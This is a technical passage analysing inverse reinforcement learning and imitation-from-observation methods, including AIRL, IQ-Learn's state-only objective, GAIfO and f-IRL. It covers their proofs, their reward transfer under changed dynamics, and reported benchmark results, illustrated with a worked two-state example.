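The corrections vanish quickly here, but with neural networks and limited data they might not. Fu and colleagues warn that a reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this problem, they train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

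### The 2018 experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. Every action in one state earned a reward of 1, and all other rewards were 0. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g also took the action as input, AIRL learned a shaped reward. The transition matrices were random, which normally makes the next state uncertain, so the state-only result goes beyond what the proof covers.

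Two harder tests changed the environment after the reward was learned. In the first, a point mass had to get round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The opening was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for the test. A new policy was then trained on each learned reward in the changed environment. The scores are averages over five runs.

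| Method | Reward inputs | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, reusing the old policy | None | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the reward learned by state-only AIRL produced almost the same score as the true reward. On the ant, it produced 41% of the true reward's score, but it was the only learned reward that got the ant to move forwards. The ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that was not in any demonstration.

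The comparison between the two AIRL versions is the most informative in the table, because only the inputs to g differ. GAN-GCL's results are weak evidence about state-only rewards, since the method already performed badly in the original tasks. In the continuous tasks, AIRL probably also benefited from using a linear function for g and a neural network only for h, which left g little capacity to store complicated shaping. Linearity was not enough by itself, because the state-action version also had a linear g and still failed.

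Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on ordinary imitation, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment.

| Task | Random policy | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state-only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
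| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |

When its reward included actions, AIRL did about as well as GAIL. Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the view that learning a reward is an inefficient way to imitate. Later comparisons have been less favorable to AIRL. In Diwan and colleagues' tests, it scored about half as much as GAIL.

The state-only version performed worse than the state-action version, especially on Half-Cheetah. There it covered only 67% of the distance from a random policy to the expert, whereas the state-action version slightly beat the expert. One possible reason is that the standard Half-Cheetah reward subtracts a penalty for large actions, which g(s) can't express. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the standard Ant reward has such a penalty too, and the drop in performance on Ant was much smaller.

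### Random transitions

When an action can lead to several states, the advantage depends only on the state and the action, but AIRL's f also depends on which next state occurs, through γh(s'). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that the discriminator may then be unable to reach 1/2 everywhere, which breaks the proof at its first step. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but an estimate that is correct on average does not guarantee that the classifier will learn the right g and h.

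The two-state example shows how the error arises. Suppose each button leads to the wrong state 10% of the time. The discriminator has to reproduce log π(a|s) from the next state, which is now only a noisy indicator of the action. As with any noisy measurement, the fitted relationship is too weak. By my calculation

The learned reward still favours B, but training settles at a reward difference of about 0.68 instead of 1. The learner presses R about 57% of the time, compared with 60% for the expert.

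Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace the sampled next state with an average over a learned model of the dynamics:

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s')] − φ(s)

This f no longer depends on chance, so it can represent the advantage exactly if the model is accurate. Zhan and colleagues bound the resulting errors in the reward and the policy's performance, and show that the performance gap vanishes as the model's error goes to zero. They report that their policies outperform those of existing methods in randomised locomotion tasks and are competitive in deterministic ones. The learned model also generates extra training data for the policy, so the new shaping term may not fully explain the faster learning.

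Their reward R takes the action as an input, which brings back the shaping ambiguity that AIRL's g(s) removes. A state-only reward can still be combined with the averaged shaping term, and in the noisy two-state example this combination recovers the correct difference of 1.

### The rank condition in large state spaces

The condition rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, which *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes in place of decomposability, is not sufficient, as the junction task showed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it both necessary and sufficient.

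It is not necessary either, as a three-state example from *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows. The first and third states lead only to themselves, and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank of P − I is 1 rather than 2, and the paper concludes that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty. All three states then share a predecessor, so the potential must be constant and the demonstrations do determine the reward. The matrix P loses this information because it averages over the actions.

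Another problem is that the derivation starts by assuming that γP − I has rank |S| − 1. This matrix is invertible for every discount factor γ below 1, so its rank is |S|. Letting γ approach 1 does not fix the derivation for an agent that discounts future rewards.

The argument that the condition usually holds depends on a random-matrix model, in which each row of P is drawn from all possible distributions over next states. In that model, P − I has one singular value of zero and the others cluster around 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern. But when maze walls are added to the simulations, the singular values move further from 1 as the walls get wider. The model also lets every state lead to every other state in one step, which is impossible for a robot or in a maze.

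*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that AIRL's framework is sound, so poor transfer must come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm inside it. This does not follow, because the rank condition does not establish that the reward is identifiable, but the algorithm does seem to matter.

### The choice of policy optimiser

Several researchers replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds its own entropy bonus, and found that the learned rewards transferred badly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's data. In four locomotion tasks, AIRL learned faster and performed clearly better with SAC than with PPO, coming close to the expert.

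SAC imitated better than PPO, but the rewards learned with it transferred worse. The tests covered three changes to the maze and two to the ant, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long, with five random seeds each. Rewards learned with SAC performed poorly whichever algorithm retrained the policy. Rewards learned with PPO performed almost as well as the true reward when SAC retrained the policy. The result also held for rewards saved at six points during the last million training steps, so it was not due to a lucky stopping time.

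The paper blames the entropy bonus. It proves that a reward recovered with SAC has the form

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γαE[log π(a'|s')]

where α is the weight of SAC's bonus. The last term contains the policy's log-probabilities, which depend on the training environment. But the proof assumes that the expert maximises return alone while the learner also maximises entropy. If both have the same entropy bonus, as in the model behind AIRL, the log π terms cancel and only ordinary shaping remains.

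A better argument for the same suspicion is that AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus, so SAC adds a second one. With α = 1 in the two-state example, the learner presses R only 57% of the time, and g(B) − g(A) settles at 1.11 instead of 1. The extra bonus harms the imitation more than the reward, which is the opposite of what the experiments found, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

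*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends the same combination of PPO and SAC for a different reason. Algorithms that learn from old data can correct for the change in policy by weighting each sample by a ratio of probabilities, but these ratios add variance. Standard SAC does not use such weights, so this argument does not directly apply to it.

Testing an algorithm that reuses old data without an entropy bonus would be a good way to separate the two explanations. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tried one, TD3, but its gradients vanished during imitation. The advice to use PPO to learn the reward is reasonable and based on experiments, but it still has no settled explanation.

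### Which part of the discriminator to reuse

The criticism that the policy's log-probability stays in the reward also depends on what a practitioner saves after training. The table shows the retrained agent's probability of moving to B in the two-state example, assuming AIRL trained perfectly in the original environment.

| Saved reward | Original environment | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| g(s) | 0.622 | 0.622 |
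| f, using the actual next state | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| f, stored as a number for each state and action | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| f − log π, with the old policy | 0.500 | 0.731 |

Evaluating f at the actual next state works because the shaping terms also telescope in the new environment, leaving g(s). The same procedure fails with IQ-Learn's Q-function because it leaves log π instead. Storing f for each state and action keeps the old environment's next states, which turns f back into log π.

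The last row is the reward that AIRL's policy received at the end of training. In the original environment it is zero everywhere. After the swap it rewards actions that the old policy avoided, so the agent overshoots. The algorithm in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* transfers this same quantity, log D − log(1 − D). That is harmless if π is the new agent's own policy, because −log π is then an entropy bonus. If π is the old policy, the reward still depends on the old environment, which can be avoided by saving only g.

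## Changing inverse soft Q-learning to recover state-only rewards

AIRL gets a state-only reward by giving one of its two networks only the state as input. IQ-Learn's single Q-function still needs the action as an input, so Garg and colleagues change the training objective to make the implied reward the same for every action.

### Why the state value is not enough

An obvious first attempt is to learn V(s) instead of Q(s,a). A state-only reward has one unknown number per state, and so does V. For a fixed policy π whose action distribution in state s has entropy H_π(s),

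r(s) = V(s) − H_π(s) − γE_π[V(s')]

and each V corresponds to exactly one state-only reward. Garg and colleagues point out that V can be learned in this way, but that the policy can then no longer be read off. The policy is exp(Q − V), and Q(s,a) is r(s) + γE[V(s')|s,a]. Since r(s) is the same for every action, it cancels, leaving

π(a|s) ∝ exp(γE[V(s')|s,a])

To use this formula, the learner has to know where each action leads. In the two-state example, the learner can tell from V(A) = 1.948 and V(B) = 2.948 that B is the better state, but not which button leads there. A Q-function stores that information.

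A learner with a model of the dynamics doesn't have this problem. It can compute the policy from V and maximise

E_expert[φ(V(s) − log Σ_a exp(γE[V(s')|s,a]))] − E[V(s₀)]

which is concave in V for the same reason that IQ-Learn's objective is concave in Q. Learning V alone therefore fails only for a learner without a model, which is the case Garg and colleagues want to cover.

### Where the action enters the reward

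In the original game, the best reward for a fixed policy satisfies φ'(r) = ρ/ρ_E, the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. Each visit count is the number of visits to the state times the probability of the action there, so the ratio splits into two factors:

φ'(r(s,a)) = [ρ(s)/ρ_E(s)] · [π(a|s)/π_E(a|s)]

Only the second factor depends on the action. Garg and colleagues remove it by replacing the expert's policy π_E with the learner's own policy π wherever it appears in the expert's part of the objective. The game becomes

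max over r, min over π:  E_mix[φ(r(s,a))] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π)

where E_mix takes states from the expert and actions from the learner. For a fixed policy, each state-action pair now contributes ρ_E(s)π(a|s)φ(r) − ρ(s)π(a|s)r. Setting the derivative to zero cancels π(a|s) and gives

φ'(r(s,a)) = ρ(s)/ρ_E(s)

The right-hand side is the same for every action. If φ is strictly concave, as it is for the χ² penalty, only one value of r satisfies the equation, so the best reward depends only on the state.

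The table shows both rewards for a learner that presses the buttons at random. With φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) and α = 0.5, the reward is one minus the ratio.

| State, action | ρ(s)/ρ_E(s) | π/π_E | Product | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, L | 1.140 | 1.324 | 1.509 | −0.51 | −0.14 |
| A, R | 1.140 | 0.803 | 0.915 | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| B, L | 0.891 | 1.324 | 1.180 | −0.18 | 0.11 |
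| B, R | 0.891 | 0.803 | 0.716 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The original reward favours pressing R because the expert presses it more often than the learner does, whereas the new reward favours only being in B.

The change also helps when there are few demonstrations. The original reward can fall without limit for any state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, but the new reward can do so only for states that never appear in them.

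### The objective in terms of Q

Writing the reward in terms of Q, as in the original method, gives

J*(Q) = E_mix[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − E[V(s₀)]

The objective no longer depends on the expert's actions and takes only states from the demonstrations, so in principle it also works for imitation from state-only demonstrations.

The learner's actions in E_mix come from π_Q, the policy proportional to exp Q, which changes whenever Q does. Garg and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to this policy, which treats its probabilities as constants when computing the gradient. They explain only that this prevents gradients from passing through the policy, but training would go badly wrong without it.

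The simplest case is γ = 0, where the reward is just Q. The expert's states then contain no information about its preferences, so the learner should press the buttons at random. Setting Q to zero everywhere does this and gives J* = −log 2 = −0.693. If the gradient could also change the weights, the learner could raise J* by keeping Q(s,L) at zero and lowering Q(s,R) until it almost never pressed R. The very low reward for R would then have almost no weight, and J* would rise towards 0. The learner would become deterministic without any evidence from the expert to support it. With the weights held constant, lowering Q(s,R) reduces J* overall, so the random policy is the best one.

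With the stop-gradient, training no longer maximizes a single fixed function, because the weights change after every update. The concavity of the original objective therefore does not guarantee convergence.

### Learning without the expert's actions

It may seem odd that a learner can find out which button to press from data that don't mention buttons. The information is in the states that the expert reaches next. To see this, leave out the penalty, so that φ(x) = x, and use the fact that E[V(s₀)] equals E_expert[V(s) − γV(s')]. The objective becomes

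E_mix[log π_Q(a|s)] + γ(E_expert[V(s')] − E_mix[V(s')])

In the original method, the first term was behavioural cloning. Here it amounts to the learner cloning itself, and its gradient is zero when the weights equal the current policy. The second term raises the value of states that the expert moves to and lowers the value of states that the learner would move to from the same starting points.

In the two-state example with a random learner, the expert's discounted count of moves to B is 1.245, and the learner's would be 1. Multiplying the difference by γ gives 0.122, which is also the first gradient the explicit state-only learner received for its reward in B.

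This second term also changes how potential shaping affects the objective during training. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that adding any function c(s) to the Q-function changes only the penalty in IQ-Learn's original objective. In the new objective, it also changes the second term, unless the learner already moves between states as the expert does.

### What reward the method settles on

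Training comes to rest when the policy is soft-optimal for the reward and the reward matches the ratio of visits. In the two-state example, let g be r(B) − r(A) and let q be the learner's probability of choosing R. Then q = 1/(1 + exp(−g/2)), and

g = 2α[(1.5 − q)/0.878 − (0.5 + q)/1.122]

The last column of the table shows how often an agent moves to B if someone swaps the effects of the buttons and retrains it on the stored values of r(A) and r(B).

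| α | r(A) | r(B) | Gap | Learner's probability of R | Chance of moving to B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 5 | −0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 50 | −0.54 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Limit | −0.56 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.622 |

As the penalty weakens, the gap approaches its true value. This does not happen with the original objective, whose reward still favours R however weak the penalty is. The corresponding figure in the last column would be 0.424.

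Averaging the originally learned reward over the expert's actions in each state also gives a state-only reward. But the gap is 0.193 instead of 1, and the retrained agent moves to B with probability 0.524. So averaging doesn't recover everything that changing the objective does.

The first row of the table nearly matches the point where AIRL's discriminator got stuck when f depended only on the state, because with α = 0.5 the reward is 1 − ρ/ρ_E, which is close to log(ρ_E/ρ) when ρ and ρ_E are similar. IQ-Learn can avoid this by using a larger α, which multiplies the remaining mismatch to offset the entropy bonus that pulls the learner towards random choices. A smaller entropy bonus has the same effect. Garg and colleagues use an entropy weight of 0.01 in their continuous-control experiments, and with that weight, α = 0.5 would act like α = 50 in the table.

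In the limit, the learner matches the expert's state visits exactly and has the highest entropy of all policies that do. An explicit learner with a state-only reward reaches the same solution, so both have difficulty imitating experts whose rewards depend on their actions. For example, if two actions have identical effects, the learner uses them equally often, even if the expert always avoided one.

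### The monotonic-improvement theorem

Garg and colleagues prove a guarantee for a slower version of the algorithm. Start from any Q-function. In round k, freeze the current policy π_k, use it to choose the actions in E_mix, and maximise the objective over Q completely. The resulting Q-function gives the policy π_{k+1}. The theorem is that

D_f(ρ_{k+1}‖ρ_E) − H(π_{k+1}) ≤ D_f(ρ_k‖ρ_E) − H(π_k)

where D_f is the divergence between state visits that corresponds to the chosen φ. For the χ² penalty, it is the sum over states of αρ_E(s)(ρ(s)/ρ_E(s) − 1)². Each round therefore leaves the learner at least as good as before at combining two aims, visiting the expert's states and keeping its entropy high.

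The proof has three steps:

1. Round k is an ordinary IQ-Learn problem with an imaginary expert, who visits states as often as the real expert but acts like π_k. The new policy therefore minimises the divergence from this imaginary expert's state-action visits, minus entropy.
2. The old policy π_k was also a candidate, so the new policy scores at least as well. For π_k, the action probabilities in the ratio cancel, and its score is exactly the right-hand side of the theorem.
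3. For π_{k+1} the action probabilities do not cancel. But f is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, averaging the ratio over actions can only reduce the divergence. The left-hand side of the theorem is therefore no larger than the new policy's score.

The theorem assumes that φ is concave and never decreases. The χ² choice of φ decreases above x = 2α, so it breaks the second condition. Holding φ constant at its maximum, α, for x > 2α satisfies both conditions and leaves the best rewards unchanged.

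In a finite problem where the expert visits every state, a policy that a round leaves unchanged is the global minimiser of the divergence minus entropy. Such a policy is soft-optimal for a state-only reward r with φ'(r) = ρ/ρ_E. This is exactly the condition for a minimum, and the minimum is global because the problem is convex in the occupancy measure. The sequence of policies, which never gets worse, therefore cannot stop at a suboptimal policy.

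The reward before that point is more worrying, because it still depends on the action. The pointwise argument for a state-only reward relied on the policy in E_mix being the same as the policy that the learner follows. Within a round they differ, and the factor π_{k+1}/π_k brings back the dependence on the action. In the two-state example with α = 50, starting from random presses, the rewards for (A,L), (A,R), (B,L) and (B,R) after one complete round are about −6, −16, 14 and 4. The quantity in the theorem has improved from 0.14 to −0.41, on its way to −1.33, but the reward for R is about 10 lower than for L in both states, and the gap between the states is about 20 instead of 1. That gap takes roughly two dozen rounds to come within 0.1 of its final value.

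Choosing α is therefore a trade-off, because a weak penalty brings the final reward close to the true reward but magnifies any error in the learner's visits. With α = 50, a learner that makes 0.01 too few discounted visits to B has a reward gap of about 3.

The practical algorithm updates π after every gradient step instead of finishing each round. Garg and colleagues call it an optimistic version of the algorithm they analyse. The theorem does not cover this version, neural networks, or estimates from samples.

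### The missing next state

The derivation assumes that the learner can evaluate E[V(s')] for its own action at one of the expert's states, but the demonstrations don't contain the information this requires. If the expert took action R in state A and moved to B, the demonstration records only the outcome of R. A learner that samples L in A can't evaluate E[V(s')] without the information that L would have led to A.

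If a programmer ignores this and pairs the learner's action with the recorded next state, the learning signal disappears. That signal was the difference between the states that the expert reaches and those that the learner would reach, and the two are now the same. The penalty does not help, because every action in a state is paired with the same recorded next states. The best Q-function then gives all actions equal values, and the learner presses buttons at random, however many demonstrations it has.

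In describing their state-only experiments, Garg and colleagues do not specify whether the next states came from the environment or from a learned dynamics model. Sampling from the environment requires resetting the simulator to each of the expert's states so that the learner can try its own action there, and a real robot usually cannot be reset this way. A learned model avoids the reset, but it must make accurate predictions for actions that the expert may never have taken. If there are only a few discrete actions, such a model would also let the learner use the concave objective in V, which needs no stop-gradient.

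If the expert's actions are available and only a state-only reward is needed, the learner can instead keep the recorded transitions and weight each by π(a|s)/π_E(a|s), estimating π_E by behavioural cloning. For a random learner in the example, the weights are 0.80 for R and 1.32 for L. Weighting this way gives the correct objective on average without a model, but the weights become erratic for actions the expert rarely takes.

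In continuous control, IQ-Learn's code also penalises squared rewards on the learner's own transitions, where the next state does result from the action. This penalty pulls Q(s,a) towards γV(s'), which gives some information about which actions lead to valuable states. A learner might therefore still imitate reasonably well with mismatched next states on the expert's side, but the argument that its reward depends only on the state would no longer hold.

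### Experiments

The only evidence about the reward itself is one plot, from a maze where a point mass has to reach a goal while avoiding a barrier on the right. Garg and colleagues trained the method on this maze and plotted the recovered reward, which is high on all sides of the goal. They take the lack of a preferred direction as a sign that the reward doesn't depend on the action.

The picture fits that conclusion but supports it only weakly, because a map with one colour per position cannot show how much the reward varies between actions there. One could check this directly by computing Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] for many actions in the same state and reporting the spread. Garg and colleagues do not report this spread or compare the map numerically with the true reward.

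"IQ-Learn: Inverse soft-Q Learning for Imitation" reports that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers correlate strongly with the true ones, with coefficients of 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. The paper presents these as results for IQ-Learn in general, not for the state-only variant. The Hopper coefficient is also calculated from total rewards over whole episodes. Shaping terms largely cancel in these totals, so a recovered reward can correlate highly with the true one and still depend on the action.

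The documentation of EconIRL, a software package for inverse reinforcement learning and related economic models, reports a later test of the original objective on a simulated problem with 21 states and 3 actions. The learned policy was close to the true one and lost little performance when the transitions changed, but the method did not recover the reward in any configuration tested.

The numerical results for the state-only objective concern imitation. Garg and colleagues tested the objective without expert actions, using complete trajectories and letting the learner act in the environment.

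| Task | 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 452 ± 50 | 485 ± 25 |
| LunarLander | 20 ± 102 | 220 ± 69 |
| Hopper | 2,507 ± 345 | 3,465 ± 51 |

With ten demonstrations, the method does well on all three environments, reaching 98% of the expert's return of 3,533 on Hopper. With one demonstration, it reaches 71% on Hopper, whereas the original IQ-Learn, which uses the expert's actions, matches the expert. The drop is largest on LunarLander, where the spread between runs is several times the average. Garg and colleagues describe these environments as simple, and found that slowly updated copies of the Q-network ("target updates") helped stabilise training.

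Al-Hafez and colleagues had much less success. They tested IQ-Learn without expert actions on simulated robots, using 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations and five random seeds, and replaced the missing actions with samples from the current policy. One version of IQ-Learn did not converge in any environment, so they left it out of their plots. The other, which estimates the learner's return from the telescoped values V(s) − γV(s'), did train, but they conclude that the approach does not perform well on standard benchmarks. Their own method, which predicts the expert's missing actions from successive states, performed about as well as it did with the real actions.

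This conflicts with the Hopper result above, and the two papers don't give enough detail to determine why. Al-Hafez and colleagues reimplemented all the methods in a common framework and checked that their versions performed about as well as the originals. The way they obtained the next state for the sampled actions may be part of the explanation, since they don't specify it either. Good imitation with this objective seems to depend on implementation choices that neither paper describes.

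### A reward made of visit counts

As in the original method, the χ² reward is zero in any state that the learner and the expert visit equally often. This is a problem when the learner cannot affect how often it visits a state. In the earlier task with a junction and two rooms, the learned reward at the junction is zero for every α, whether the expert's true reward there is 0 or 3. The objective yields one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and nothing in the result shows that the choice was arbitrary.

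When α is finite, the learned reward also depends on the dynamics under which the expert was recorded. If each button leads to the wrong state 10% of the time and the expert's true reward stays the same, the learned gap drops from 0.20 to 0.14 at α = 0.5, but only from 0.96 to 0.94 at α = 50. Garg and colleagues list dependence on the dynamics as a limitation of IQ-Learn's rewards, and they make no exception for the state-only version.

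They also did not test transfer. Their robustness experiments change where the agent starts or where the goal is, but not what the actions do. They never froze the state-only reward and trained a new policy on it, which is the test Fu and colleagues used to argue for state-only rewards.

Before running that test, one should save the reward as a separate function of the state, because computing it from the Q-function and the new environment's next states would only reproduce the old policy, as with the original method. With α = 50, the retrained agent would move to B after the swap with probability 0.382 if the reward were computed that way, and 0.618 if r(A) and r(B) were saved beforehand.

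In a larger problem, saving the reward means fitting a network r(s) to the values of Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] in the training environment. Garg and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, learning an explicit reward model from the trained Q-function. The implicit method would then end with a reward model, which an explicit learner has from the start. It still avoids solving for a policy after every change to the reward, but it needs a second fitting step, which adds its own errors.

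## Demonstrations that show states but not actions

The state-only version of IQ-Learn does not need the expert's actions, although Garg and colleagues changed the objective mainly so that the reward would not depend on the action. In many settings, the expert's actions are unavailable. A video of a dancer shows poses but not muscle activations, and motion capture of a person walking contains no motor commands for a robot.

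If a reward depends only on the state, a learner can estimate the expert's expected return, E_expert[r], from states alone. An explicit learner with a state-only reward can therefore learn from demonstrations without actions. But AIRL, which can learn a state-only reward g(s), still needs the expert's actions because its discriminator compares exp f with the learner's probability of the action that the expert took. Learning from states alone also does not require a state-only reward, since a learner can guess the missing actions and fit a reward on states and actions.

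| Demonstrations | Reward on states and actions | Reward on states only |
|---|---|---|
| With actions | IQ-Learn | AIRL with g(s) |
| Without actions | LS-IQ with predicted actions | f-IRL |

Some methods instead learn a reward on transitions, r(s,s'), which is neither state-only nor state-action. It needs no actions, but it can still distinguish two actions that lead to different states.

### A different meaning of "implicit"

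Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call learning without the expert's actions "implicit imitation" and learning with them "explicit imitation". These labels refer to the demonstration data and are independent of how a method represents its reward. IQ-Learn, for example, learns its reward implicitly, but counts as explicit imitation when the expert's actions are recorded. f-IRL learns an explicit reward from states alone, which makes it implicit imitation.

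This usage goes back to work by Price and Boutilier from 1999 onwards. It is especially confusing in Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, because the paper's "Deep Implicit Imitation Q-Network" also learns a Q-function. The agent receives the environment's true reward and uses the expert's states to learn faster, so it doesn't need to recover a reward.

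### Predicting the missing actions

An inverse dynamics model predicts which action led from one state to the next. Al-Hafez and colleagues train one alongside LS-IQ. The model learns from the agent's own transitions, where the actions are known, by minimising the squared error of its predictions. It then predicts the expert's actions, which LS-IQ treats as if they had been recorded. This assumes that the agent and the expert have the same dynamics, even if they behave differently.

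The resulting reward is the usual implicit one, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], which depends on the action. In the two-state example, a few random presses are enough for the model to learn that only R leads to B, so it can fill in every missing action. IQ-Learn with a weak penalty would learn the same reward from the completed data as from recorded actions, including the spurious preference of 0.40 for R over L.

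LS-IQ did about as well with predicted actions as with real ones in the tests where IQ-Learn's observation-only objective did poorly. Al-Hafez and colleagues also report that its returns were at least as good as those of GAIL and a GAIL variant, both of which used state transitions in place of actions.

An inverse dynamics model's main weakness is that it depends on the behaviour that produced its training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that action a caused a transition is proportional to π(a|s)P(s'|s,a), where π is the learner's policy. Suppose each button in the two-state example leads to the wrong state 10% of the time, so the expert presses R 59.9% of the time. If the model trains on random presses and the learner samples action labels from it, only 56.3% of the expert's steps are labelled R. If the learner then imitates these labels and the model retrains on the learner's new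 behaviour, the share rises to 58.6%. Repeating this process raises it to 59.4% and eventually to the expert's 59.9%.

This supports updating the model throughout training, as LS-IQ does. However, LS-IQ's model predicts a single action instead of a distribution, so it can't correct itself in quite this way. Al-Hafez and colleagues also tried models that predict distributions and found no notable benefit, perhaps because their simulated robots behave almost deterministically.

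A single prediction can also fail when several actions lead to the same next state. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and end up in the same place, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the two actions, which steers the car into the obstacle.

### A discriminator on transitions

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (GAIfO; Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) replaces the action in GAIL's discriminator with the next state. The discriminator D(s,s') learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's, and the policy receives a high reward for transitions that look like the expert's. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) states formally that GAIfO minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and learner's distributions over transitions. Several policies can produce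 the same transitions with different actions. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the expert, not to copy its actions.

When each action leads to a different state, as in the two-state example, the action can be inferred from the next state. GAIfO's reward then has the same values as GAIL's, so it is not state-only.

GAIfO's reward depends on the outcome of an action, not on which button produced it. Suppose the reward is frozen early in training, when the learner still presses the buttons at random, and a new agent is then trained on it with the buttons' effects swapped. With GAIfO's reward, the new agent moves to B with probability 0.57 from A and 0.58 from B, the same as without the swap. With GAIL's reward stored for each state and button, the probabilities are 0.46 and 0.45. But like GAIL's, GAIfO's reward becomes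 the same everywhere once the learner matches the expert.

Torabi and colleagues found that GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL on simulated control tasks, even though GAIL had the expert's actions. In most tasks, GAIfO also did much better than behavioural cloning with an inverse dynamics model. When the demonstrations were images, GAIfO fell short of the expert but matched a reinforcement-learning agent that had the true reward and the same kind of images. The use of images may therefore have limited GAIfO's performance.

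GAIfO can fail when the learner cannot physically reproduce the expert's transitions. Suppose an expert robot moves two cells per step along a corridor and the learner can move only one. Both pass through cells 0, 2 and 4, but they have no transitions in common. A perfect discriminator can then reject every transition the learner makes, which gives the policy no direction for improvement. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) identifies such infeasible transitions as a difficulty for GAIfO. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) proposes estimating from the robot's own experience which of the expert's transitions are feasible, and weighting them accordingly when training the discriminator. Another remedy is to match only the states, which Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*,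 describe as the usual approach when the expert and the learner have different dynamics.

### Matching states with an explicit reward

f-IRL learns an explicit reward r_θ(s) from the expert's states alone. Ni and colleagues derive the exact gradient of the divergence between the expert's state distribution and that of the soft-optimal policy for r_θ. For runs of T steps and entropy weight α, it is

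∇L(θ) = (1/αT) · cov(Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t))

The covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories, and ρ_E and ρ_θ are the expert's and the learner's state distributions. The choice of divergence determines the decreasing function h. For the forward KL divergence, h(u) = −u, so gradient descent raises the rewards of states that tend to occur on trajectories with a high total ratio of expert to learner visits. A classifier on single states estimates the ratio.

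In one-step runs of the two-state example, with α = 1 and a learner that presses the buttons at random, the ratios are 0.755 for A and 1.245 for B. The covariance gives an update of +0.122 for B's reward and −0.122 for A's, the same as the first step of dual ascent. In longer runs the two methods can differ, because f-IRL's update also depends on which states occur together.

The exact gradient gives little guidance when the learner's trajectories are far from the expert's, so in their robot experiments Ni and colleagues compute the covariance on a mixture of both. This biases the gradient until the two distributions match.

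The comparison used one demonstration and three random seeds. All reward functions and discriminators took only states as input. The scores are fractions of the expert's return, and the last column shows the result with 16 demonstrations.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Ant, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
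| f-MAX, reverse KL (adversarial) | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Maximum-entropy IRL with a state-only reward does nearly as well as f-IRL, except on Ant with few demonstrations, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning an explicit reward on states, and less from f-IRL's new gradient. The AIRL scores come from a soft actor-critic version that Ni and colleagues could not get to work despite extensive tuning.

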